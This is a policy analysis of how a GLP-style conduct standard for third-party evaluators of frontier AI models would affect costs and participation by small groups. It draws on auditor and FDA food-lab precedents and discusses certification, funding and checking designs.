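One person would have to be study director, since software can't take responsibility for the evaluation. The role costs little in a team of four, where somebody already leads the project. In a university, though, that person may be a doctoral student whose professor has never read the code. The role matters more when several organizations share the work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI developers. They expect some audit teams to combine large firms with specialists, and warn that accountability can become diluted among them.

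Storing a protocol in advance is almost free. The group writes down the tasks, prompts, scoring rules and statistics, and a version-control program dates every change and keeps the old text. Deciding what the protocol should say takes staff time. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document what each benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, to read test items themselves where possible, and to consider whether the material was in the model's training data.

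Evaluators can't plan all of their work in advance. Finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, which the guide calls capability elicitation, is largely trial and error. If evaluators stop too early, they may report that a dangerous model is harmless. GLP exempts range-finding studies, and an AI standard could similarly let evaluators experiment on practice tasks and apply the protocol only to the final run. Requiring a signed amendment for every new prompt would add days of work for little benefit.

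Recording the exact model version corresponds to a GLP laboratory's tests of a drug's identity, purity and stability. If anyone can download the model, the group can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the files change, and keep a copy of the files as the reserve sample. A closed model's version is harder to record because the group sees only the model's name and answers. The developer can alter the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues note that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The group could repeat a few tasks every day to look for changes, much as a toxicology laboratory keeps measuring the drug in the feed. For firm evidence, though, it needs a written statement from the developer, which costs very little if the developer cooperates.

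Software saves the most on logging. In the network test, a program can automatically log every prompt, reply, command and score from all 500 attempts. People still have to record why they restarted a crashed run, dropped a broken task or changed a human grader's score, and someone who wanted a flattering result would be most tempted to leave these decisions out. The group also has to show that its scoring program works, because a bug that counted successful break-ins as failures would make the result wrong even if the logs were complete.

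The independent quality check remains expensive. A program can recalculate every figure in the report from the logs, but somebody has to read a sample of the attempts and judge whether the model failed because the task was too hard, because it refused, or because the simulated network had crashed. Another AI model could read all 500 attempts and flag the odd ones, though a person would still have to check a sample of its judgements. The human checker has to understand agents and not have worked on the evaluation, which may rule out everyone in a group of four. Brundage and colleagues also mention a stricter check, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats the audit. This could nearly double the cost of the network test.

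Storage for the archive is cheap, but someone has to look after it for years, and the group has to protect logs that contain working attacks or a developer's secrets. The group also can't keep a sample of a closed model, so once the developer withdraws it, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, however good the records are.

Inspections take time for both inspectors and the evaluators they inspect. Inspectors could avoid travel by reading logs remotely, but might need the developer's permission to see confidential ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Governments would approve the non-profit's standards, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

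### An estimate for three evaluators

All the figures in this estimate are hypothetical. The three evaluators are a university group, a non-profit with 30 staff and a commercial testing company. Each evaluation costs $100,000 before the standard applies, including about $70,000 for staff. Staff time costs $900 a day, or roughly $200,000 a year. The study director's extra work, the protocol and the filing add five days of staff time to each evaluation, and the independent check adds another five.

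The fixed work grows with the organization, but more slowly than its number of evaluations:

| | University group | Non-profit | Testing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per year | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Setting up the system, spread over five years | 12 days a year | 20 days a year | 40 days a year |
| Training, archive and updating procedures | 15 days a year | 25 days a year | 60 days a year |
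| Preparing for and answering inspectors | 8 days a year | 10 days a year | 20 days a year |
| Permanent quality staff, if the standard requires them | 1 person | 1 person | 2 people |

Dividing by the number of evaluations gives the extra cost of each one:

| Extra cost per evaluation | University group | Non-profit | Testing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed work | $15,750 | $4,950 | $1,800 |
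| Study director, protocol and filing | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Permanent quality staff | $100,000 | $20,000 | $6,667 |
| Total with permanent quality staff | $120,250 | $29,450 | $12,967 |
| Total with a checker hired at $1,200 a day | $26,250 | $15,450 | $12,300 |

A standard that requires permanent quality staff would more than double the price of the university's evaluations and raise the price of the testing company's by 13%. If evaluators could hire a checker by the day, prices would rise by 26% for the university and 12% for the company. A permanent quality officer at the university would have only ten days of checking to do in a year, so the group would be paying almost entirely for idle time. The non-profit has a cheaper option because, with 30 staff, it can usually find a competent colleague who didn't work on the evaluation to do the checking.

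Under most reasonable assumptions, the added cost depends mainly on whether the standard requires a permanent quality officer or allows a hired checker. Even if the university found an officer for $100,000 a year, the standard would add about $70,000 to each evaluation. If all the fixed work took twice as long, the cost with a hired checker would rise to $42,000, well below the cost with a permanent officer.

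Two other assumptions could matter almost as much. The first is that the university needs 60 days, worth $54,000, to set up its system. The University of Kentucky spent $623,000 on a GLP system. At that price, spread over the same five years, the university in the estimate would pay about $83,000 extra per evaluation even with a hired checker. Kentucky had to write procedures for work with large animals, so its figure is probably much too high for a group that works on computers. The second assumption is that the group needs no special security. If the standard required a guarded room and separate computers, at $150,000 a year, they would add $75,000 to the cost of each of the university's evaluations and $2,500 to each of the company's.

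### Why small evaluators might drop out

Accreditation rules could favour large organizations even if the checks were cheap. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting organizations based on their certified staff and quality management systems, and say that some buyers, such as governments, could require accreditation. A big consultancy probably already has a quality management system, but a university research group almost certainly doesn't.

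They also want auditing to be continuous, with periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. This makes sense for models that change every few weeks, but it requires staff on call. A university can fit a GLP study around the academic year because the study has fixed start and end dates. It can't easily promise to examine a release it hadn't planned for within a week, especially when many of its staff are marking exams.

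Brundage and colleagues also worry about liability. Auditors usually have far less capital than the developers they assess, and a developer whose share price falls after a critical report might sue. They expect some auditors to respond by turning down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent assessment. A conduct standard could raise or lower the risk of liability. Good records help an honest evaluator defend its work in court, but a signed statement of compliance also gives the other side's lawyers a list of rules to check that work against.

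Developers may prefer large certified firms. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members' practices for using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developer. A manager who hires a well-known certified firm can defend the choice if something goes wrong. Sponsors of toxicology studies have a similar reason to choose laboratories inside the OECD system. The Klimisch score is an example of how a stated preference can become the default.

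Inspectors' habits might have a similar effect. An inspector who spends most of the year at large companies may come to expect a separate quality department and thick manuals from everyone. GLP laboratories similarly misread the rule on quality staff. For AI this is only an extrapolation, because there are no inspectors to study.

A standard that is slow to update could also waste small groups' time. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards traditionally take years to update while AI capabilities change within months, and that rigid standards can become box-ticking exercises. A large firm can afford to run an outdated test for the inspector and a better one for its own purposes, but a group that does two evaluations a year may have to choose between them.

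### Why cost might not be what stops them

Contract laboratories probably dominate toxicology more because the work requires animals and special buildings than because of GLP. Evaluators of AI models need neither, and they can rent computing by the hour and pay nothing between projects. The same conduct standard should therefore lead to less concentration among AI evaluators than among toxicology laboratories, especially since software keeps most of the records.

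Small evaluators also already face larger barriers than the cost of a conduct standard. The university would pay $26,250 if it hired a checker, which is well under half of what it spends on staff for the evaluation and less than a fifth of a hypothetical $150,000 for human baselines. A group that can't get a developer's permission to test an unreleased model can't run an official evaluation, even if it has the money to meet the standard.

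A certificate might even help an unknown group get access from a developer. The developer's security team has little information about such a group, and a certificate would at least show that somebody had checked its procedures. The Frontier Model Forum gives added expertise and independent methods as reasons to use outside assessors, and small specialists can offer both. Brundage and colleagues see accreditation as a way to bring in academics, with extra training for students, postdoctoral researchers and professors who already have many of the technical skills. They doubt that a large enough pool of disinterested auditors can form quickly without academics. Self-interest doesn't explain this part of their proposal, because several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for early accreditation and would face more competition if academics were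 trained.

India's GLP laboratories attracted sponsors from 48 countries, which offers some support for the idea that certification creates opportunities. But mutual acceptance of data gave those laboratories a legal advantage, while nothing obliges an AI developer to give a certified evaluator access, so whether certification would help a little-known group is a guess.

A standard could save small groups some work if it came with usable instructions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that few resources for evaluating AI cover the whole process, give practical guidance or come with evidence that they work. A new evaluator has to invent many of its own procedures. Free tools already help a little. The International Network points evaluators to programs such as Inspect and Moonshot, which include many public benchmarks, and the AI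 Security Institute has released an Engineering Playbook.

The case that a standard would not shut groups out is stronger if evaluators can contract out their quality checks. Access and staff would then remain the main obstacles for most groups. A standard that required permanent quality staff would probably push out nearly every group that runs only two or three evaluations a year, unless a university or donor paid for the staff's idle time.

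### Small auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

For nearly 25 years, auditors of American public companies regulated themselves by reviewing one another's work. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It required these auditors to register with the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and accept its inspections, which began in 2003.

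*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 small auditors left the public-company audit market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Each had fewer than 100 clients registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Inspection may not explain all the departures, because other parts of the act also made the work more demanding. Firms that left could still audit private companies, just as a university group that gave up official assessments could still publish research about AI models.

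The auditors that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules, and reviewers and inspectors had found more serious faults in their work. Their clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox take this as a sign of better audits, and conclude that inspections improved auditing by giving weak firms a reason to leave.

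The evidence from non-compliance is close to circular, because an auditor that plans to leave has little reason to follow the new inspector's rules. Its non-compliance may reflect that plan rather than bad audits. The going-concern opinions are better evidence because they concern what auditors told investors, though a new auditor may be more cautious simply because the client is unfamiliar.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, tested the result using discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to change reported profits, and the likelihood that clients would later restate their accounts. By these measures, they did not find that the small auditors that left were worse than the small firms that replaced them. The two studies use different measures and comparison groups, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Together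 they show that many small firms left, but how much the public gained remains uncertain.

The auditors' case supports the forecast of exclusion. It also suggests that a regulator should not measure the quality of AI evaluators by their compliance with its conduct standard, because the groups that dropped out would almost automatically look bad. It would be fairer to check whether those groups had missed dangerous abilities that other evaluators found.

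Losing AI evaluators could do more damage than losing auditors. A public company must have an auditor, so if its audit firm leaves the market, it has to find another. Under the EU's Code of Practice, an AI developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one. Financial audits are also fairly standardized, whereas only a few groups may know how to test for a particular biological or cyber risk.

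### Food laboratories and the FDA's accreditation programme

When the FDA detains imported food at the border, the importer can pay a private laboratory to show that the food is safe. FDA's *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods* (2021), the final rule for a new accreditation programme, describes concerns that some importers swapped samples, or had several tested and submitted only the passing results. The programme requires importers to use accredited laboratories for certain tests, and the laboratories send the results directly to the FDA. It also covers some tests of eggs, sprouts and bottled water. Joining is voluntary for laboratories, but once the requirement takes effect for a test, those outside the programme can no longer do that test for these purposes.

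Laboratories accredited under the FDA's food-testing rule have to meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds, plus some extra conditions. The FDA expected the rule to cost between $5.8 million and $9.6 million a year in total. Its economic analysis, *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods (LAAF)*, estimated that the average cost for a laboratory without ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation would be $237,137 initially and $374,655 a year after that.

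These averages are probably too high for a typical small laboratory. They come from a survey of 30 accredited laboratories with links to FDA funding agreements, of which 18 replied, some from memory years later. The FDA calculated its averages from the lowest, median and highest answers for each item, so a few high answers raised them. For example, the median answer for software and monitoring systems was $44,627, but the highest was $460,000. Adding up the medians instead gives roughly $60,000 initially and $260,000 a year. Salaries make up $164,000 of the yearly total, or 63%, which fits the AI estimate's finding that permanent staff matter most to the cost.

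The economists then predicted which laboratories would join by comparing this cost with the income from the tests:

| Type of test | Laboratories doing it | Already had ISO/IEC 17025 | Expected to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported food | 106 | 44 | 10 to 44 |
| Eggs | 15 to 38 | 5 to 14 | 15 to 21 |
| Sprouts and bottled water | 70 to 200 (sprouts only) | 85% to 95% (sprouts only) | 60 to 190 |

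Ten laboratories, all accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, already did 82% to 86% of the covered tests on imported food. The 62 laboratories without that accreditation did 4% to 7%, and the FDA expected none of them to pay for it. The covered tests on sprouts brought in an average of $800 a year per laboratory, so only laboratories that were already accredited had a reason to join.

The FDA expected seven to ten egg laboratories to pay for ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation so they could join. In the case with 38 laboratories, 24 had no accreditation and the remaining income could cover the cost for only seven, so the other 17 would lose the work. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the economists compared the cost of accreditation with the laboratories' whole income from the tests, and that income also has to cover the cost of running them.

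In all, the economists expected about 250 laboratories to stay out. Their estimate of the cost, about $460 per laboratory, covers switching to an accredited laboratory (mainly the extra postage for samples) but not the fees that the excluded laboratories would lose. An egg laboratory earned an average of $199,238 a year from the covered tests, so losing them could hurt it badly, while the loss would barely affect a sprout laboratory. Exclusion would also affect AI evaluators unevenly, since a salaried professor can give up official assessments more easily than a non-profit that depends on them for income.

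The FDA originally assumed that 170 laboratories would take part. Its later paperwork statement, *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods*, uses an estimate of 160 to calculate hours, which doesn't show how many had joined. Record-keeping takes about 900 hours per laboratory, nearly half a full-time job, although many of these laboratories would have kept most of the records anyway for ISO/IEC 17025. The statement treats all of them as small businesses and says the paperwork places no undue burden on them. In 2021, the economists had found that the rule would have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses, mainly because of the one-off costs.

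The programme has nevertheless been slow to find enough laboratories. The FDA won't make accreditation compulsory for a test until it decides that there is enough capacity, and it then gives importers six months' notice. It first found enough capacity in mid-2024, two and a half years after the rule, and only for mycotoxins, which are poisons produced by moulds (FDA's *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods* (2024)). Its economists had expected the costs for imported food to start one to two years after the rule, partly because commenters said there were already enough laboratories. In 2026 the FDA still had not found enough capacity for tests of eggs, sprouts and bottled water, though its economists had expected the costs for those to start within three years (FDA's *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods (LAAF) Program & Final Rule*).

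The FDA had expected four accrediting bodies and eight joined, so a shortage of them doesn't seem to be the cause. Laboratories may have been waiting for the tests to become compulsory before paying for accreditation, while the FDA was waiting for laboratories to join before making the tests compulsory. The total number of participants also doesn't show which areas of testing lack laboratories, because the FDA's public register, *Laboratory Accreditation for Analyses of Foods Program*, counts a laboratory as active if it is accredited for even one area. An AI programme could have dozens of certified evaluators and still have none that can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

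## Choices in a standard that decide who can take part

In the estimate for three evaluators, the quality-staff rule alone determined whether a university group would pay an extra $26,250 or $120,250 per evaluation. Several other choices in a conduct standard for AI evaluations affect who can take part, and American legislators have already made some of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists laws on outside assessment of AI that four states passed in 2026. Most concern independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

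### What triggers the standard

A standard for every evaluation would stop developers from calling a careless test "research" and then showing it to a regulator. But it would also apply to a doctoral student who tests a chatbot for a paper, and the student would find it easier to drop the project than to comply. GLP avoids this problem by applying only to studies meant for a regulator. California considered a similar limit. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a draft of SB 813, the state's law on IVOs, covered audits that check compliance with state law and assessments that follow an advanced safety standard.

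Official use is the better trigger, but developers can exploit it. A developer could commission five informal evaluations and submit only the most flattering, much as some food importers submitted only passing tests. Registration would make this harder. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing starts that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. A regulator could refuse reports without a registered plan and require developers to disclose every registered evaluation, including abandoned ones.

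Not every official use needs an outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may justify the expense. They would have lawmakers set the criteria for requiring an evaluation, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. The Frontier Model Forum instead lets developers decide when outside assessment is "appropriate", so a developer could skip the evaluation most likely to embarrass it.

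If the standard's trigger is too narrow, officials will start to cite reports labelled as exploratory in their decisions. If it is too broad, academics will publish fewer evaluations once the standard takes effect.

### Whether to certify an organization, a team or an evaluation

Certifying organizations, as California's SB 813 will do, gives developers a list of evaluators whose reports will count. But the certificate doesn't show who will do the work, and certification suits organizations that already have formal management systems. Places may also be limited. Connecticut's pilot programme allows at most five IVOs, so a small group could be qualified and still be left out.

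Specialists can take part more easily when a team can be certified for just one kind of work. Kalkar and colleagues propose this for IVOs, so that approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not extend to assessing cyberattacks. Several specialists could also form a consortium, with one of them accountable for the whole evaluation. But Kalkar and colleagues also want an IVO's designation to depend on its staff holding up-to-date personal certificates. Researchers could keep these certificates when they change jobs, but a group of four might lose its designation when one person leaves. A grace period of about six months would help.

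Certifying each evaluation separately is the cheapest option for a group that does official work once every two years, because the group pays nothing in between. But the regulator would have to examine every file, and the developer wouldn't know until the end whether the report counted. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, combines a licence with a lighter version of this certification. Under the bill, a senior person at the IVO signs each report to certify that it is accurate, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules.

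The bill also lets a licensed IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists. The subcontractor must meet every obligation that applies to its part of the work, including those on staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A university group could therefore take part without applying for its own licence, but it would still have to do most of the work of complying.

A sensible combination is to certify teams for particular kinds of work and require a signed statement for each evaluation. The regulator should then watch for reports by people not named in the team's application and for a growing queue of applications.

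### One level or several

With a single level, a developer can't shop for the weakest check. But the level has to be either too lax for the most dangerous models or too expensive for everything else. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead, and give rough costs that they describe as very uncertain:

| Level | Basis of the conclusions | Who does the audit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
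| AAL-1 | Mostly the developer's own statements, plus a few weeks of tests | One organization or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Mostly direct evidence, gathered over months | Accredited organizations, with subcontractors if needed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer does not pay | Several million dollars a year |
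| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose determined deception | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. The university group's extra $26,250 would be only 4% to 9% of the cost of an AAL-1 audit, although a longer audit would need more checking.

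These levels depend on how much confidence a decision needs, so a small evaluator must meet the same requirements as a large one for important work. Small groups may therefore never get past AAL-1. At AAL-2, for example, auditors should not depend too heavily on one client. Other industries often limit each client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. Under those limits, an evaluator with a $1 million contract would need total fees of at least $6.7 million to $10 million a year. A non-profit with 20 staff would probably fail this test, while a university might pass if the rule counted all of its income. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI because there are so few clients.

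The FRONTIER Act bases its requirements on the size of the developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. Those above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer but would not need a licence, so new evaluators could do some of the official work. Size is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to risk, since a smaller developer could release the more dangerous model.

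Levels have failed if major decisions rest on AAL-1 reports, or if after several years no small evaluator has moved up.

### Who checks the work

| Who checks | In favour | Against | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Cheap, and knows the methods | May go easy on a friend or a boss | The checks almost never find anything |
| A shared office | Several small groups split the salaries | Needs enough users, and sees competitors' secrets | Evaluations wait weeks for a checker |
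| A contractor | No cost between evaluations | Few people are qualified, and some also work for developers | The same few contractors check everyone |
| The regulator | Independent of the evaluator | Needs expert staff, and may defend reports it has already approved | A backlog, or few corrections after approval |

A standard could accept any checker who is competent, did not work on the evaluation, and can report problems to someone with the power to fix them. The FDA settled on a similar rule in 1987. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise let a small IVO rely on detailed protocols and declarations of interest instead of a compliance team.

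The oversight body would then inspect a sample of finished evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues suggest choosing some at random and adding others that are high-stakes or attract credible complaints. If the body keeps finding serious errors that an evaluator's own checker missed, the arrangement isn't working. The inspections would also show whether one kind of checker misses more than another. If so, the regulator could tighten the rule for that kind alone.

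Their proposal would require an evaluator whose conclusion lacks support to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, which could ruin a small group. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. That is ten times the computing bill for the whole Princeton project. A cap on the cost of repeat tests, or insurance against it, would keep one mistake from closing a competent group.

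### Who pays

An evaluator that pays for its own work owes the developer nothing, but only groups with donors, grants or salaried professors can afford this. Evaluators can do much more work if the developer pays, but they then have a conflict of interest. For example, METR's investigation of OpenAI's models depended on $400,000 of tokens from credits that OpenAI paid for.

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer pay for its annual audit, but would not let the payment depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider a rule like this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

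A levy makes developers fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, developers must pay into a fund, and an administrator chooses the evaluator and pays it in stages without seeing the findings. A developer can object that an evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but can't pick a friendlier one. Part of the fund would pay for shared methods, training and support for new entrants.

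The cost to developers would be small. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top group spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, and two AAL-2 audits a year, at $1 million each, would add about 0.06%. Deciding who runs the fund is harder. Tech Policy Press' proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. This fund could start without a new law, but the industry would control it and could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both developers and evaluators from running the fund they propose.

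A levy can still favour large evaluators. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators bid by writing detailed plans, for which they aren't paid, and the winner then waits for each stage payment. The administrator could reduce both problems by paying shortlisted small bidders for their plans and giving the winner an advance.

Public grants are independent of developers, and a government can direct them to neglected risks. But they depend on yearly budgets, a problem familiar to the universities in IR-4. The best arrangement is probably to fund official evaluations through a compulsory levy and use grants to support new groups and research that no developer wants. Regulators should be suspicious if evaluators chosen by developers report fewer serious problems than evaluators assigned by the fund, or if the fund keeps hiring the same few organizations.

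### What to do with uncertified results

Refusing uncertified results is simple and predictable, but it could force a regulator to ignore a professor's evidence that a model on sale helps people make weapons. Giving uncertified results less weight is a compromise, but with bisphenol A, a preference for certified studies was enough to leave hundreds of academic studies with little influence.

Judging each result by its methods is the fairest approach, but it takes the most expert time. A free checklist, *Audit Cards* (2025), could make this faster. It covers the evaluators' expertise, their access to the system and their conflicts of interest, and is meant as a flexible guide. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that researchers state what material is available, to whom and under what restrictions, and how strong a claim it can support,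 so that readers need not simply trust or reject the claim.

Evaluators can't publish everything. According to the AI Security Institute, a Canadian government paper favours being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons. For tests involving such material, the regulator would have to read the files in private.

It also makes sense to treat reports of danger differently from reports of safety. If an uncertified group says a model produced working attack code, the regulator can often repeat the test in a day. If the group says it found nothing, the regulator has to trust that the group searched hard enough. Certification is therefore much more useful for reports of safety. An uncertified warning should at least prompt a quick retest.

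A regulator that says it judges methods can check this by removing the evaluators' names and certificates from a sample of reports and having a second team score them. If the scores change much, the regulator is still relying on certification.

### How the standard starts

California is starting by regulating evaluators, and Illinois by requiring audits. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must act on how it will select and regulate IVOs, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). But the law doesn't require developers to hire one, so an evaluator may pay to qualify and get no work. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. It names no body to approve the auditors, who only have to be competent and financially independent. This creates work for small evaluators immediately, but unqualified firms might also win some of it.

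The FDA's food-testing programme stalled when laboratories and the agency seemed to be waiting for each other. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by starting the requirement one year after the government licenses the first IVO that has capacity to take a client. One IVO is too few, since it could charge what it liked and might not cover every risk. It would be better to start the requirement once each main risk has at least three qualified evaluators, with a public deadline for reviewing progress if they don't appear.

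During the transition, regulators could accept evaluators provisionally and inspect their first few reports. Kalkar and colleagues would start with expertise and documented quality practices, which an authority can check now, and require validated methods as they become available. Phasing the rules in gives small groups time to learn, but it also lets weak evaluators stay longer. The phase-in has gone wrong if many evaluators are still provisional years later.

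Free templates and logging tools help small groups most, since a large firm can write its own. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a good starting point for a standard protocol. Advice on what to leave out is also useful, and INESIA, the French government's AI evaluation institute, tells evaluators with limited resources to start by working out what matters to the decision. However, people may fill in a template instead of thinking, and identical answers in reports on very different models would be a warning sign.

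The standard should also set a date for reviewing its burden on evaluators, and the review should be able to tighten rules as well as relax them. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the size thresholds for developers every two years, but the government could only raise them. Virginia's General Assembly has been more cautious, ordering a study, due in November 2026, of whether the state needs a framework for IVOs and whether licensing them would be feasible. The study could prevent an expensive mistake, but it leaves evaluators without rules in the meantime.

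### When a small evaluator gets it wrong

The main objection to easing the rules is that a dangerous model does the same harm whether a group of four or a firm of 4,000 failed to spot the danger. The FDA made this argument about laboratories in 1979. The argument supports applying the same checks to every official evaluation, but not requiring evaluators to have permanent quality-assurance staff or a large income.

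The effect of a weaker evaluator also depends on whether it replaces a stronger one or works alongside it. Suppose a large firm misses a dangerous ability in a model 20% of the time and a small group misses it 30%. If the small group replaces the firm, the risk of a miss rises from 20% to 30%. If both test the model and their mistakes are unrelated, the risk that both miss it falls to 6%.

Real evaluators make some of the same mistakes, particularly if they share methods and professional circles. If the small group missed 80% of what the firm missed, the combined risk would be 16%, only slightly lower than with the firm alone. A second evaluator also costs money and produces more false alarms. For the most dangerous abilities, though, a regulator has good reason to add a small group with different methods as a second tester, and to be much more careful about using it as the only one.

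### Figures to collect

The regulator should start collecting figures before the standard takes effect, so that it has a baseline. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff who assess the safety of advanced AI. They want public reports on auditing capacity and quality at least quarterly. California will require annual reports from designated IVOs, but groups that never apply won't have to file one. A regulator therefore also needs to survey evaluators that don't take part, whereas India's survey covered only certified laboratories.

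Four figures would show most of the effect on participation:

- **Evaluators by type:** how many universities, non-profits, companies and government bodies are certified, for which risks and in which countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found too few evaluators from the Global South.
- **Share of official work:** how many official evaluations each type carries out, and what they are worth. Ten certified universities with 1% of the work would be participating mostly on paper.
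- **Cost per evaluation:** testing and compliance costs separately, for evaluators that do a few evaluations a year and for those that do many.
- **Time to certification:** the median and the longest wait, along with the number of applicants that gave up and their reasons.
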